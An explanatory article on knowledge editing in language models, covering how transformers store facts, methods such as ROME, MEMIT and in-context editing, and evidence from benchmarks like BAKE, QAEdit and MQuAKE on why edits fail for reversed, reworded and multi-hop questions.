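# Why knowledge edits in language models fail when the question is reversed, reworded or combined with another fact

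## How a language model stores a fact and how an edit changes it

Knowledge editing, or model editing, means changing single facts in a trained language model without retraining it from scratch. Language models learn facts from their training text, and some of those facts are wrong or go out of date. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model from 2019 that still assigns a higher probability to Theresa May than to Boris Johnson as the British prime minister. Retraining is too expensive to repeat for every correction, so researchers have developed cheaper methods that alter a small part of the model or add a statement to its input. An edited model usually repeats the new fact when the question has the same form as the edit, but it often fails when the question is reversed, reworded or needs a second fact.

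### From text to prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An autoregressive model takes a sequence of tokens and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To produce text, a program picks one token using these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Next-token training rewards the model for this prediction and nothing else. At each position in the training text, the procedure looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and computes the cross-entropy loss:

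loss = −log P(next token | earlier tokens)

With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 when the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, and about 1.39 when the probability is 0.25. The procedure adds up these losses and shifts the model's weights, the numbers in its matrices, in the direction that lowers the sum. For the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", one of these losses falls as the model gives "France" a higher probability after "Paris is the capital of".

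Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers, the hidden state, at each token position and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two contributions to it:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into next-token probabilities.

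In an autoregressive model, a causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Without the mask, the model could copy the correct token from the text ahead during training. The mask also keeps the hidden states at "Paris" the same whether the sentence continues with "is the capital of" or "lies on the river". Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) point out in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* that the subject's position gathers attributes without access to relation words to its right, and that the model selects the relevant attribute later, at the position where it predicts the answer.

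### Facts as triples, layers as memories

Researchers who study editing write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). They prompt the model with the subject and relation, and count it as having the fact if it predicts the object. Asking for the capital of France reverses the triple's direction, because the question starts from the object and needs the inverse relation. The notation doesn't specify whether a model that can complete the original prompt can also answer the reversed question.

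The usual account of where the facts sit begins with Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. An MLP layer has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The first matrix expands the hidden state, typically to four times its width according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), and the second brings it back to its old size. Leaving out constant terms, Geva and colleagues write the layer as

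FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

where x is the input vector, f the nonlinear function, and K and V the two matrices. Each row of K acts as a pattern detector. The better the input matches it, the more weight the corresponding row of V gets in the output.

To test this reading, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 rows of K from a 16-layer model and retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings that most activated each row. Graduate students found at least one recognisable pattern for every row, such as text about television shows or text ending in a range of times. The evidence for V is weaker. In the upper layers, the top-ranked token of a row of V matched the token that followed the sentence beginning that most activated the corresponding row of K in at most about 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input also activated hundreds of rows at once, so the idea that each fact is stored in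 one cell is too simple.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat the second matrix, W, as a memory that receives a vector k, the key, and returns a vector v = Wk, the value. Later editing methods build on this coarser view. The key here is the whole pattern of activity between the two matrices, whereas Geva and colleagues used the word for a single row of the first matrix.

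Their evidence on location comes from a method called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then added noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens and restored one internal state at a time to its original value. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLP contributions had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

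From this, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that while the model processes the last token of the subject, MLPs in the middle layers look up what the model has learned about that subject, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. This describes the average case, and individual facts can differ. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and the last word of the name hardly mattered.

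### Ways to change a fact

The simplest method, fine-tuning, continues the model's training on sentences that contain the new fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented facts about invented celebrities, using 30 wordings of each fact. Mitchell and colleagues note that fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit, so that the new answer fails to carry over to related questions, or answers to unrelated questions change too. Some versions therefore restrict how much the weights can change.

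Mitchell and colleagues' method, MEND, trains small auxiliary networks to produce the update. These networks take the gradient, the weight change that ordinary fine-tuning would call for, and turn it into a more targeted one. Their training rewards right answers to related inputs, including rewordings, and penalises any shift on unrelated inputs. A MEND editor therefore learns to make edits that work on reworded questions, at least for the kinds of rewording in its training data.

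A locate-then-edit method picks the layers that seem to hold the fact and computes a small change to their weights. ROME, by Meng, Bau and colleagues, is the standard example. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists another family of methods, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds new parameters to hold the new facts.

An edit can also leave the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) defines such an edit as a text placed before the question that switches the answer from the old object to the new one. This resembles retrieval, in which a system fetches documents and adds them to the prompt, but *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two by purpose. Retrieval supplements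 what the model knows, while an in-context edit should override one fact and leave the rest alone. The edit lasts only as long as the text stays in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could infer "B is A" when "A is B" was in its prompt, so the reversal failure concerns facts stored in the weights.

### The ROME update

Suppose the new fact is (s, r, o*), with subject s, relation r and new object o*. ROME first computes a key k* for the subject. It runs the model on short texts that end with the subject's name, each with a different random opening of 2 to 10 tokens. In one chosen middle layer, it records the activations between the two MLP matrices at the last token of the name, then averages them across the texts to get the key. The random openings are meant to make the key depend less on the text before the name.

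ROME then searches for the value v*, a vector that makes the model predict o* when substituted for the MLP's output at the subject's last token. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "[subject] is a", so that the subject keeps its other properties. The model's weights have not changed yet.

Finally ROME writes the pair into the layer's second matrix:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

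- W is the matrix before the edit and Ŵ the matrix after it.
- C equals KKᵀ, where K now stands for the layer's existing keys, set side by side as columns. ROME estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text. It records which directions the keys commonly take, and C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- Λ is a column vector: the gap between the wanted value v* and the value Wk* that the old matrix returned, divided by a single number.
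- The sign ᵀ turns a column into a row. A column times a row gives a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same row, hence the name Rank-One Model Editing.

The formula solves a least-squares problem. Let V now hold the values for the existing keys K. Among all matrices Ŵ that return exactly v* for k*, ROME uses the one with the smallest squared error ‖ŴK − V‖² on the old pairs. If W was already the best fit to those pairs, then WC = VKᵀ. With the new constraint, the solution satisfies ŴC = VKᵀ + Λ(k*)ᵀ. Subtracting the two equations gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λ(k*)ᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ on the right gives the update. The requirement Ŵk* = v* determines Λ.

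Two successors, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, appear often in the experiments. MEMIT (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*) writes thousands of facts at once and spreads each change over several layers. AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *AlphaEdit*) projects the update so that a sample of the keys to be preserved still return the same values. Suresh and Hariharan (2026, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*) found that this protection weakens after about 5,000 successive edits.

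### How far an edit reaches

The edited matrix handles every later query, and each query arrives with its own key. Multiplying Ŵ by an arbitrary key k gives

Ŵk = Wk + (v* − Wk*) × share

share = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*

So each query gets its old value plus some share of the change. For k = k* the share is 1, as intended.

If keys have only two coordinates, C is the identity matrix and k* = (1, 0), then the denominator is 1 and the share is the first coordinate of k. A paraphrase with key (0.8, 0.6) gets 80% of the change, and a query with key (0, 1) gets none, so the layer's output for that query is the same as before the edit. The share for one step of fine-tuning on one token follows the same formula with C as the identity, because the gradient for a weight matrix is also a column times a row, and the row is the layer's input. Mitchell and colleagues use this property of the gradient.

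Real keys have thousands of coordinates, and their overlap can be small. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, measured a normalised similarity based on the product kᵀC⁻¹k* in LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. When they reworded the subject, as in "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", the similarity generally fell from 1.0 to below 0.4. Rewording only the text after the subject doesn't change the subject's key, because of the causal mask.

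This arithmetic covers only one layer and does not yet explain the failures. Whether a share of 80% changes the answer depends on how strongly the model favoured the old object and on what the later layers do with the value. The formula also does not predict which key a reverse question will produce. Meng and colleagues describe ROME edits as directional, meaning that changing a statement and its reversed form takes two edits.

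### What the tests ask

*Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses an edit that makes Paris the capital of England instead of France. The table follows this example and adds a multi-hop question.

| Test | Example question | Answer after a successful edit | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Paris is the capital of … | England | efficacy, reliability |
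| Paraphrase | Paris is the political center of which country? | England | generalization |
| Reverse | What is the capital of England? | Paris | reversibility |
| Multi-hop | On which island is the country whose capital is Paris? | Great Britain | a form of portability |
| Unrelated facts | Marseille is a city in which country? | France, as before | locality, specificity |

A paraphrase test changes the words but keeps the order of subject and object. To answer the multi-hop question, the model needs the edited fact and then a second fact about where England lies. England is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the answer.

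Many relations have more than one correct answer when reversed. For example, Kafka is the only author of *The Trial*, but "Kafka has written …" has many correct endings. For such relations, Ma and colleagues ask the model to judge whether a reversed statement is true or false.

Whether an edit passes a test depends as much on the scoring as on the question. In CounterFact, the set of deliberately false edits that Meng, Bau and colleagues built, an edit passes if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. A model that gives the new object 2% and the old one 1% passes, although it would probably write something else. Unedited GPT-2 XL passed 22.2% of the direct-recall tests because it already ranked the false object above the true one.

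Other evaluations score the answer token by token but use teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes this as feeding the model the question together with the correct answer and reading off all its predictions in a single pass. If the correct answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model is given "Horacio" before it predicts "Coppola", even if its own first word would have been wrong. In free generation, the model continues from its own words, as it does in use.

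The gap between these measures is large even for direct recall. On QAEdit, a set of ordinary factual questions, Yang and colleagues found that ROME's success with a chat version of LLaMA-2 dropped from 95.5% under the usual editing evaluation to 58.5% when the model generated its answers freely. Their realistic setting also added instructions to the prompt, let the model finish its answer and used another language model as judge, but they attribute most of the inflation to the usual evaluation's use of teacher forcing and its cutting of the output at the length of the correct answer.

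Probability comparisons are still useful because they can detect a memory too weak to show up in generated text. Berglund and colleagues scored generated answers and also checked whether the correct name was more probable than a random name from the training set. A model could score zero on generated answers and still have a faint memory of the reversed fact, but a memory that the question can reach is much less likely if the correct name is no more probable than a random one.

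## Asking for an edited fact in reverse

A model that has learned a fact in one order, through fine-tuning or a computed edit, almost never produces it in the other order. Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse in 2023. Their experiments on invented people are still among the cleanest evidence for it, because these people could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data.

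### Invented people

The team had GPT-4 write pairs of names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and split them into three groups of 30. The training sentences always put the name first in one group and the description first in another. In the third group, each fact appeared in both orders, in separate documents. This group was used only for training, since it might teach a model that such facts tend to appear in both orders. Each fact had 30 wordings per order, for a total of 3,600 short documents.

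Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models of four sizes on this set and tested them with prompts that were not in the training data. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave these shares of exactly correct answers:

| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

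Strict scoring partly explains the 50.0%, because a model is less likely to reproduce a long description word for word than a name. It can't explain the 0.0% next to it, where the right answer is a name.

The models' probabilities also show no sign of a weak memory of the reversed facts. The probability of the right name did not differ significantly from that of a random name in any of the 12 training runs, three at each model size. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for the random one. The right name was slightly less likely than the random one in 11 of the 12 runs, whereas a weak memory would have made it more likely.

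The researchers then varied the set-up to help the models generalise, and nothing worked:

- They tried 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size on the smallest GPT-3 model and 12 on Llama-7b, an open model from Meta. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero.
- Larger models did no better than small ones.
- Neither the many wordings nor the group of facts shown in both orders carried over to facts shown in one order.
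- A larger set, with 100 facts per group, 100 wordings of each and 40,000 documents in all, left reverse accuracy at 0.0% in both directions.
- They also used prompt tuning, which trains a set of input vectors and leaves the model's weights alone. Llama-7b then predicted the name no better after the right description than after an unrelated one.

All of these tests add facts to a model that has already finished its main training. Berglund and colleagues cite concurrent work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who trained models from scratch on synthetic text and found that they also failed completely on reversed questions, so late fine-tuning is not the cause.

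### Reversed instructions and celebrity parents

The same failure appears when the training text is an instruction. Berglund and colleagues wrote 1,100 question-answer pairs, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". In one version of the training set, the instructions gave the question first and then the answer to use. In the other, they gave the answer first, as in an instruction to answer "Charlotte's Web" when asked about a favorite childhood book. Both versions also included 1,000 of the pairs as worked examples to show the model how to follow such instructions, and the test used the remaining 100.

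Llama-1 models with 7 to 30 billion parameters answered more than 80% of the test questions correctly when the instruction had put the question first, but fewer than 7% when it had put the answer first. The few correct answers in the second case were probably guesses, since a model that picks a trained answer on the right subject will sometimes pick the correct one.

The best-known result, which is also the weakest evidence, comes from Berglund and colleagues. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. When they asked for the child of each of the 1,573 parents it had named, it answered correctly 33% of the time. For example, GPT-4 named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but did not identify Cruise as her son.

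The two percentages come from different sets of questions. The 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction, so the forward score on those pairs is 100% by construction. The 33% is also generous, because a question counted as correct if any of ten attempts was right. Without that allowance, GPT-4 scored 28%. The researchers add that a slightly different prompt might raise the score, and that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals. Base Llama-1 models, which had no such training, showed the same gap.

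The larger problem is that nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on. Web pages about Tom Cruise mention his mother, but few pages start with her and then name him. The gap could arise because the model learned each fact in one order and could not recall it in the other, or because the parent's name appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to learn much about it. The team calls its conclusions from this test tentative, and the case for the reversal curse does not depend on them.

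### Editors in reverse

Ma and colleagues built a benchmark called BAKE (Bidirectional Assessment for Knowledge Editing) to find out whether computed edits fail in the same way. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, tested newer editors and models in the journal version, *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*.

Each BAKE edit combines two true triples with the same relation, such as (Paris, capital of, France) and (London, capital of, England). It replaces the first triple's object with the second's, producing (Paris, capital of, England). The expected answer to the reverse question, which asks for the capital of England, then changes from "London" to "Paris".

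The form of a reversed question in BAKE depends on how many answers it can have. The relation between a country and its capital is one-to-one, because each country has one capital and each capital belongs to one country. "Developed" is one-to-many, because Apple has developed many products but the iPhone has one developer. For 25 relations of these two types, the reversed question has a single answer, and BAKE includes both an open question and a yes/no question. For 20 many-to-one and many-to-many relations, such as "written by", the reversed question can have several answers, so BAKE has only yes/no questions. Xu and colleagues count 4,694 edits in the first group and 3,184 in the second.

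A filter then keeps an edit for each model only if the unedited model answers "London" when asked for the capital of England and does not already answer "Paris". Every model therefore scores zero on the reverse tests before the edit, and any later success must come from the edit.

In Ma and colleagues' original experiments, LLaMA-2 edited with ROME recalled 99.70% of the edited facts when asked in the direction of the edit. The edited model scored 0.26% on open reverse questions and 40.78% on yes/no reverse questions. The same paper introduced BIRD, an editor meant to fix this by adding terms to the editing objective so that the update reflects the relation in both directions. BIRD scored 42.72% on yes/no questions and 0.28% on open questions, which is one more right answer in 5,000 than ROME.

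The yes/no questions are a much weaker test of reverse knowledge, though their scores look like partial reverse knowledge. "Whether the capital of England is Paris?" contains the name "Paris", so the model can look up the edited fact about Paris in the usual direction and compare the result with England, without having to recall Paris from England. The right answer after an edit is also always "yes", so an edit that only made the model more likely to say "yes" would raise the score. A matching question about a third city, where the right answer is "no", would separate this bias from knowledge of the edit.

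One editor, Knowledge Neurons (KN), seemed to do far better than the others on open reverse questions. It changes individual neurons that seem to carry a fact. On GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, KN scored 41.08% on these questions, but only 38.99% on questions in the direction of the edit. Since it failed to install most of the edited facts, it can hardly have installed their reversed forms.

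The scoring method explains the puzzle. Ma and colleagues used the same pass rule as CounterFact, which only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one. When they examined KN on LLaMA-2, they found that the probability of the right reverse answer had fallen, but the gap between it and the old answer had shrunk because the old answer's probability had fallen further. Suppose a model gives London 60% and Paris 1% before an edit, and London 0.2% and Paris 0.3% afterwards. It passes the test, although it is now less likely to answer "Paris" than before. If an edit damaged a model so badly that either name was equally likely to be the more probable one, the score would be about 50%. The same thing probably happened on GPT-J, where damage explains the score of 41% better than knowledge of the reversed fact does.

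Xu and colleagues use a stricter score, which counts an answer only if it is the model's most probable one. They compare nine editors on six models, leaving out KN and BIRD. The table gives most of their results for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 on the part of BAKE that has both question forms.

| Editor | Direct recall | Reverse, open question | Reverse, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 96.41% | 0.26% | 9.37% |
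| MEND | 84.36% | 0.52% | 7.33% |
| ROME | 98.69% | 0.24% | 34.86% |
| MEMIT | 97.72% | 0.19% | 28.88% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.45% | 0.88% | 30.24% |
| GRACE | 98.18% | 3.89% | 40.34% |
| WISE | 98.58% | 4.08% | 41.22% |
| IKE | 97.99% | 51.78% | 76.83% |

GRACE and WISE don't change the original weights. GRACE replaces hidden states with stored ones when a query resembles an edit, and WISE keeps its edits in an added memory. IKE puts the new fact and worked examples in the prompt, and is the only editor here with a substantial score on open questions.

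The pattern holds across the other models. No editor that changes a model's own weights scored above 3.56% on open reverse questions. The best result from a method that doesn't put the fact in the prompt was 8.96%, for WISE on Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen-3. AlphaEdit, which came out two years after ROME, protects unrelated facts better in this test (77.31% against 53.60% on LLaMA-3) but does almost no better on reverse questions.

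Xu and colleagues also made 902 edits to the definitions of concepts, rather than to facts about named things, and tested them with yes/no questions. After ROME edited the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the model scored 99.80% on questions in the direction of the edit and 37.74% on reversed questions. Both scores were close to those for edits to facts about named things.

### Does the reverse question have one right answer?

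A failed reverse test counts against a model only if the expected answer follows from what the model learned. For example, "a mammal is a dog" does not follow from "a dog is a mammal"; the correct inverse is "mammals include dogs." *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), which studies models that fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, notes that "B is A" is only shorthand for the inverse. A fair test has to specify the inverse relation for each fact. Otherwise, it may reward a model for reversing statements that it should not reverse.

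In the celebrity test, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to "name a child of" each parent, a question with several correct answers if the parent has several children. They allowed ten attempts for this reason, but a model could still name the celebrity's sibling every time and be marked wrong.

BAKE avoids that problem by choosing relations with a single reverse answer for its open questions, but each of its edits conflicts with a fact the model already knows. For example, an edit tells the model that Paris is the capital of England but doesn't change the reverse fact that England's capital is London. Every edit has this conflict because BAKE's filter keeps an edit only if the model already knows the old reverse fact. An editor is also supposed to leave other facts alone, so one could argue that it should preserve the answer "London". But a country has only one capital in BAKE's scheme,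 so a model that accepted the edit would have to give up London.

An edited model can still give the original answer when the question is reversed. Xu and colleagues report an edit that made Geoffrey Chaucer the author of *The Adventure of Charles Augustus Milverton*, a Sherlock Holmes story. After a ROME edit, the model correctly named the story when asked for Chaucer's work, but answered "Arthur Conan Doyle" when asked for the story's author. Another edit made Hoagy Carmichael the songwriter of "Tainted Love". Asked in reverse, the model named the real songwriter, Ed Cobb, even with IKE, which had put the new fact in its prompt.

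IKE's results suggest that a new fact is much harder to reverse when the model already knows a conflicting one. GPT-3 models reversed nearly every invented fact in their prompts, whereas LLaMA-3 with IKE got only about half of BAKE's open reverse questions right. In most failures the model gave the old answer, and in a few it gave an irrelevant one. The models and prompts differ, so the comparison is rough, but a model clearly can give the old answer even when the new fact is in its prompt.

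But competition cannot fully explain the near-zero scores. If an edit had created a reverse link that was too weak to beat the old one, the probability of "Paris" should still rise, even if "London" stayed ahead. Xu and colleagues found that with most editors on LLaMA-3, the probability of the new reverse answer stayed the same or fell, and the probability of the old answer hardly changed. These edits seem not to have created even a weak reverse link.

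Neither objection applies to the experiment on invented people. Each description was meant to fit one person, and no earlier fact about the director of "A Journey Through Time" could compete with the new one. The probability comparison doesn't need a unique answer, because the trained name should still have become more likely than a random one if several people fitted the description. The objections don't apply to the reversed instructions either, since each instruction states which answer the model should give to which question. These experiments show that models can fail to reverse a fact even when the answer is clear and no earlier fact competes with it. The BAKE scores show that computed edits fail in reverse too, but the size of that failure reflects both the missing reverse link and the survival of the old one.

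### Where the effect stands now

On ordinary facts, current models show a much smaller gap between direct and reverse questions than GPT-4 did on celebrity parents. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, the newest being GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each fact, a direct question asked for the entity that comes later in the Wikipedia text, and a reverse question asked for the one that comes earlier. The study compared the two only on facts that a model could complete given the original passage up to the answer, so that a wrong answer would not simply mean the model had never learned the fact.

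Without written-out reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts when asked directly and 74% in reverse. All 13 models except Gemini-2.5-Flash did worse in reverse. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5's score by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2.

In this test, Calderon and colleagues tried to address the entailment objection by using web searches to find and discard questions with more than one answer, and by adding details where a reversed question would otherwise be ambiguous. "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" has many answers, so they ask for the film "directed by Paola Cortellesi" that premiered there. But a model can now get from the director to the film without using the festival, so some correct answers to reversed questions may come from a different fact.

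The small gap is also weak evidence about whether a model can reverse a fact that it has read in only one order. A well-known fact that a Wikipedia passage states in one order will often appear in the other order elsewhere in a large training set, so GPT-5 may have learned many of its reverse answers directly.

Calderon and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from a multiple-choice version of the test, that the models hold the link in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. When the models chose from four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine models they were easier. But the options in a reverse question include the subject of the fact. Given "Love and Money" as an option, a model can recall in the usual direction that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form this band, and match that to the question. It can therefore recognise the answer without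 a reverse link, as with BAKE's yes/no questions.

A controlled test needs facts that the model has seen in only one order. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) repeated the experiment on invented people with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can write out its reasoning. They used 120 names, 60 of which appeared only before their descriptions. They also trained the model to produce random names from the list on request, which rules out that it fails only because it never learned to output those names.

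Without reasoning, the fine-tuned model still failed on the reversed questions, even with 16 attempts at each. Chaudhry and colleagues then taught it to reason about what it had memorised. They gave a stronger model the correct answers and had it write a few example solutions, then used reinforcement learning to reward the fine-tuned model for correct answers. They held out for testing 30 of the names that the model had seen in only one order.

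The trained model scored well above chance by recalling names one at a time and checking each person's description against the question, not by reversing the facts. Asked which free-diver swam with the mythical Kraken, it recalled Cassidy Hammond, an architect, and rejected the name. It then tried Tessa Montgomery, a hoverboard racer, followed by a writer, an astronaut and many others. Each time it went from a name to a description, as in training.

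This search works only if the model includes the right name among its candidates and then recalls that person's description correctly. Both steps often fail. Accuracy on the first attempt remained low, and although more attempts helped, the model still scored well below what it reached with the training documents in its prompt. A narrower question makes the search easier, which may partly explain why reasoning helped GPT-5 so much more. A director's name leaves few films to check, whereas a description of an invented free-diver doesn't narrow down a list of 120 names.

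## Rewording the question or combining it with a second fact

Edited models do far better on reworded questions, which keep the subject and object in the same order, than on reversed ones. But their scores depend heavily on how researchers mark the answers.

Ma and colleagues tested both reverse questions and paraphrases on BAKE, scoring each by comparing the probabilities of the new and old answers. After ROME edits, LLaMA-2 passed almost none of the open reverse questions but 94.74% of the paraphrase tests. On the paraphrase tests, MEMIT scored 96.92% and MEND 70.27%. The edits did not cause all of these passes, because unedited LLaMA-2 already gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the old one in 17.09% of the paraphrase tests.

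Newer editors still do worse when the wording changes. In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaEdit on CounterFact after a series of edits. With three recent models, it scored 82% to 87% on paraphrases, 8 to 11 points lower than on the original wording.

### When the model has to write the answer

Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a benchmark in which the model has to write its answer. They took questions from three widely used question sets, kept those that the unedited model got wrong, and edited in the right answers. GPT-4 reworded the questions, for example changing "To whom was Grete Stern married?" to "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" On the chat version of LLaMA-2, six editing methods averaged 38.5% on the original questions, whereas earlier papers had reported about 96%.

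The older scoring in this comparison uses teacher forcing and gives credit for each correct token, unlike BAKE's pass rule. To find out how much this raised the scores, Yang and colleagues varied the parts of the scoring on 3,000 questions with LLaMA-3. The table gives ROME's results on the original wording, and each row keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Scoring | ROME's score |
|---|---|
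| Older scoring: question alone, teacher forcing, output cut at the length of the correct answer, credit for partly right answers | 98.5% |
| The prompt also contains instructions | 93.0% |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% |
| Another language model judges the answer right or wrong | 78.3% |
| The model runs on until it stops by itself | 55.6% |

The last step lowers the score the most, by nearly 23 points. Edited models often give the right answer and then keep writing. Asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, one wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another correctly answered "April 1st" but added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Such answers are of little use to a reader, but the model has recalled the fact, so the lowest score understates how many edits it can recall.

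The results for reworded questions show the same drop. These are the scores of four editors on QAEdit with LLaMA-3:

| Editor | Original wording, older scoring | Original wording, free answer | Reworded, older scoring | Reworded, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 56.0% | 98.8% | 57.6% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 86.5% | 57.0% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 88.6% | 56.6% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 87.6% | 13.8% |

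When the model answers freely, rewording the question lowers ROME's score by 12 points. Scoring free answers instead of using the published method lowers its score on the reworded questions by almost 30 points. Rewording does not lower the score for fine-tuning. Most of the gap between the published paraphrase scores and the free-answer scores therefore comes from requiring a complete, clean answer, which is also hard to produce with the original wording.

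Freely generated answers can be much better than this. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-J with ROME and added a prompt that encouraged the model to answer directly (*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*). With edits to layer 5, the model answered 92.5% of the reworded questions correctly in one set of edits and 79.7% in another. When the researchers edited layer 20 instead, the scores fell to 31.7% and 28.1%, although edits at that layer still passed 73.0% of CounterFact's paraphrase tests, which only compare two probabilities. How well an edit survives rewording therefore depends on which layer is edited, and a probability comparison can miss many of the failures.

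Edited models still score far higher on reworded questions than on reversed ones. After editing with ROME, the chat version of LLaMA-2 correctly answered 41.1% of QAEdit's reworded questions when generating freely, whereas LLaMA-2 passed only 0.26% of BAKE's open reverse questions, even under the more lenient pass rule. The two benchmarks use different facts, but the paraphrase and reverse scores within BAKE are even further apart. Any explanation of these failures has to account for why an edit partly survives rewording in the same direction but almost never survives reversal.

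### Chains of facts

A model that can state a new fact in several wordings may still fail to answer questions that depend on it. If Rishi Sunak replaces Boris Johnson as British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built the *MQuAKE* benchmark from such questions.

MQuAKE takes chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, a public database of fact triples, and leaves out every chain with a fact that GPT-J could not recall. ChatGPT wrote three versions of a question about each chain, and a model passes if it answers any of the three correctly. In the larger part of the benchmark, 9,218 chains have one to four invented changes each. The other 1,868 chains use real changes from between April 2021 and April 2023.

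One chain of facts links the film *WALL-E* to its creator, Andrew Stanton, then to his employer, Pixar, and then to Pixar's headquarters in Emeryville. The edits make James Watt the creator of *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The database lists the University of Glasgow as Watt's employer, so the answer to "In which city is the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator headquartered?" should change from Emeryville to Beijing.

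Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-J on 3,000 chains with invented changes and applied the edits for one chain at a time. The first row of the table gives the unedited model's results on the same questions with their original answers.

| Editor | Edited facts recalled | Chains with every single fact recalled | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop questions with written-out reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
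| None | – | 100.0% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

After MEMIT edits, GPT-J could recall every fact in 91.3% of the chains but answered only 7.0% of the questions. Even without edits, it answered 40.5% of the questions, although it knew all the facts it needed. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) credits Press and colleagues with naming this general weakness the compositionality gap. The fair baseline for an edited model is therefore 40.5%, and the MEMIT edits lowered accuracy to 33.5 percentage points below that.

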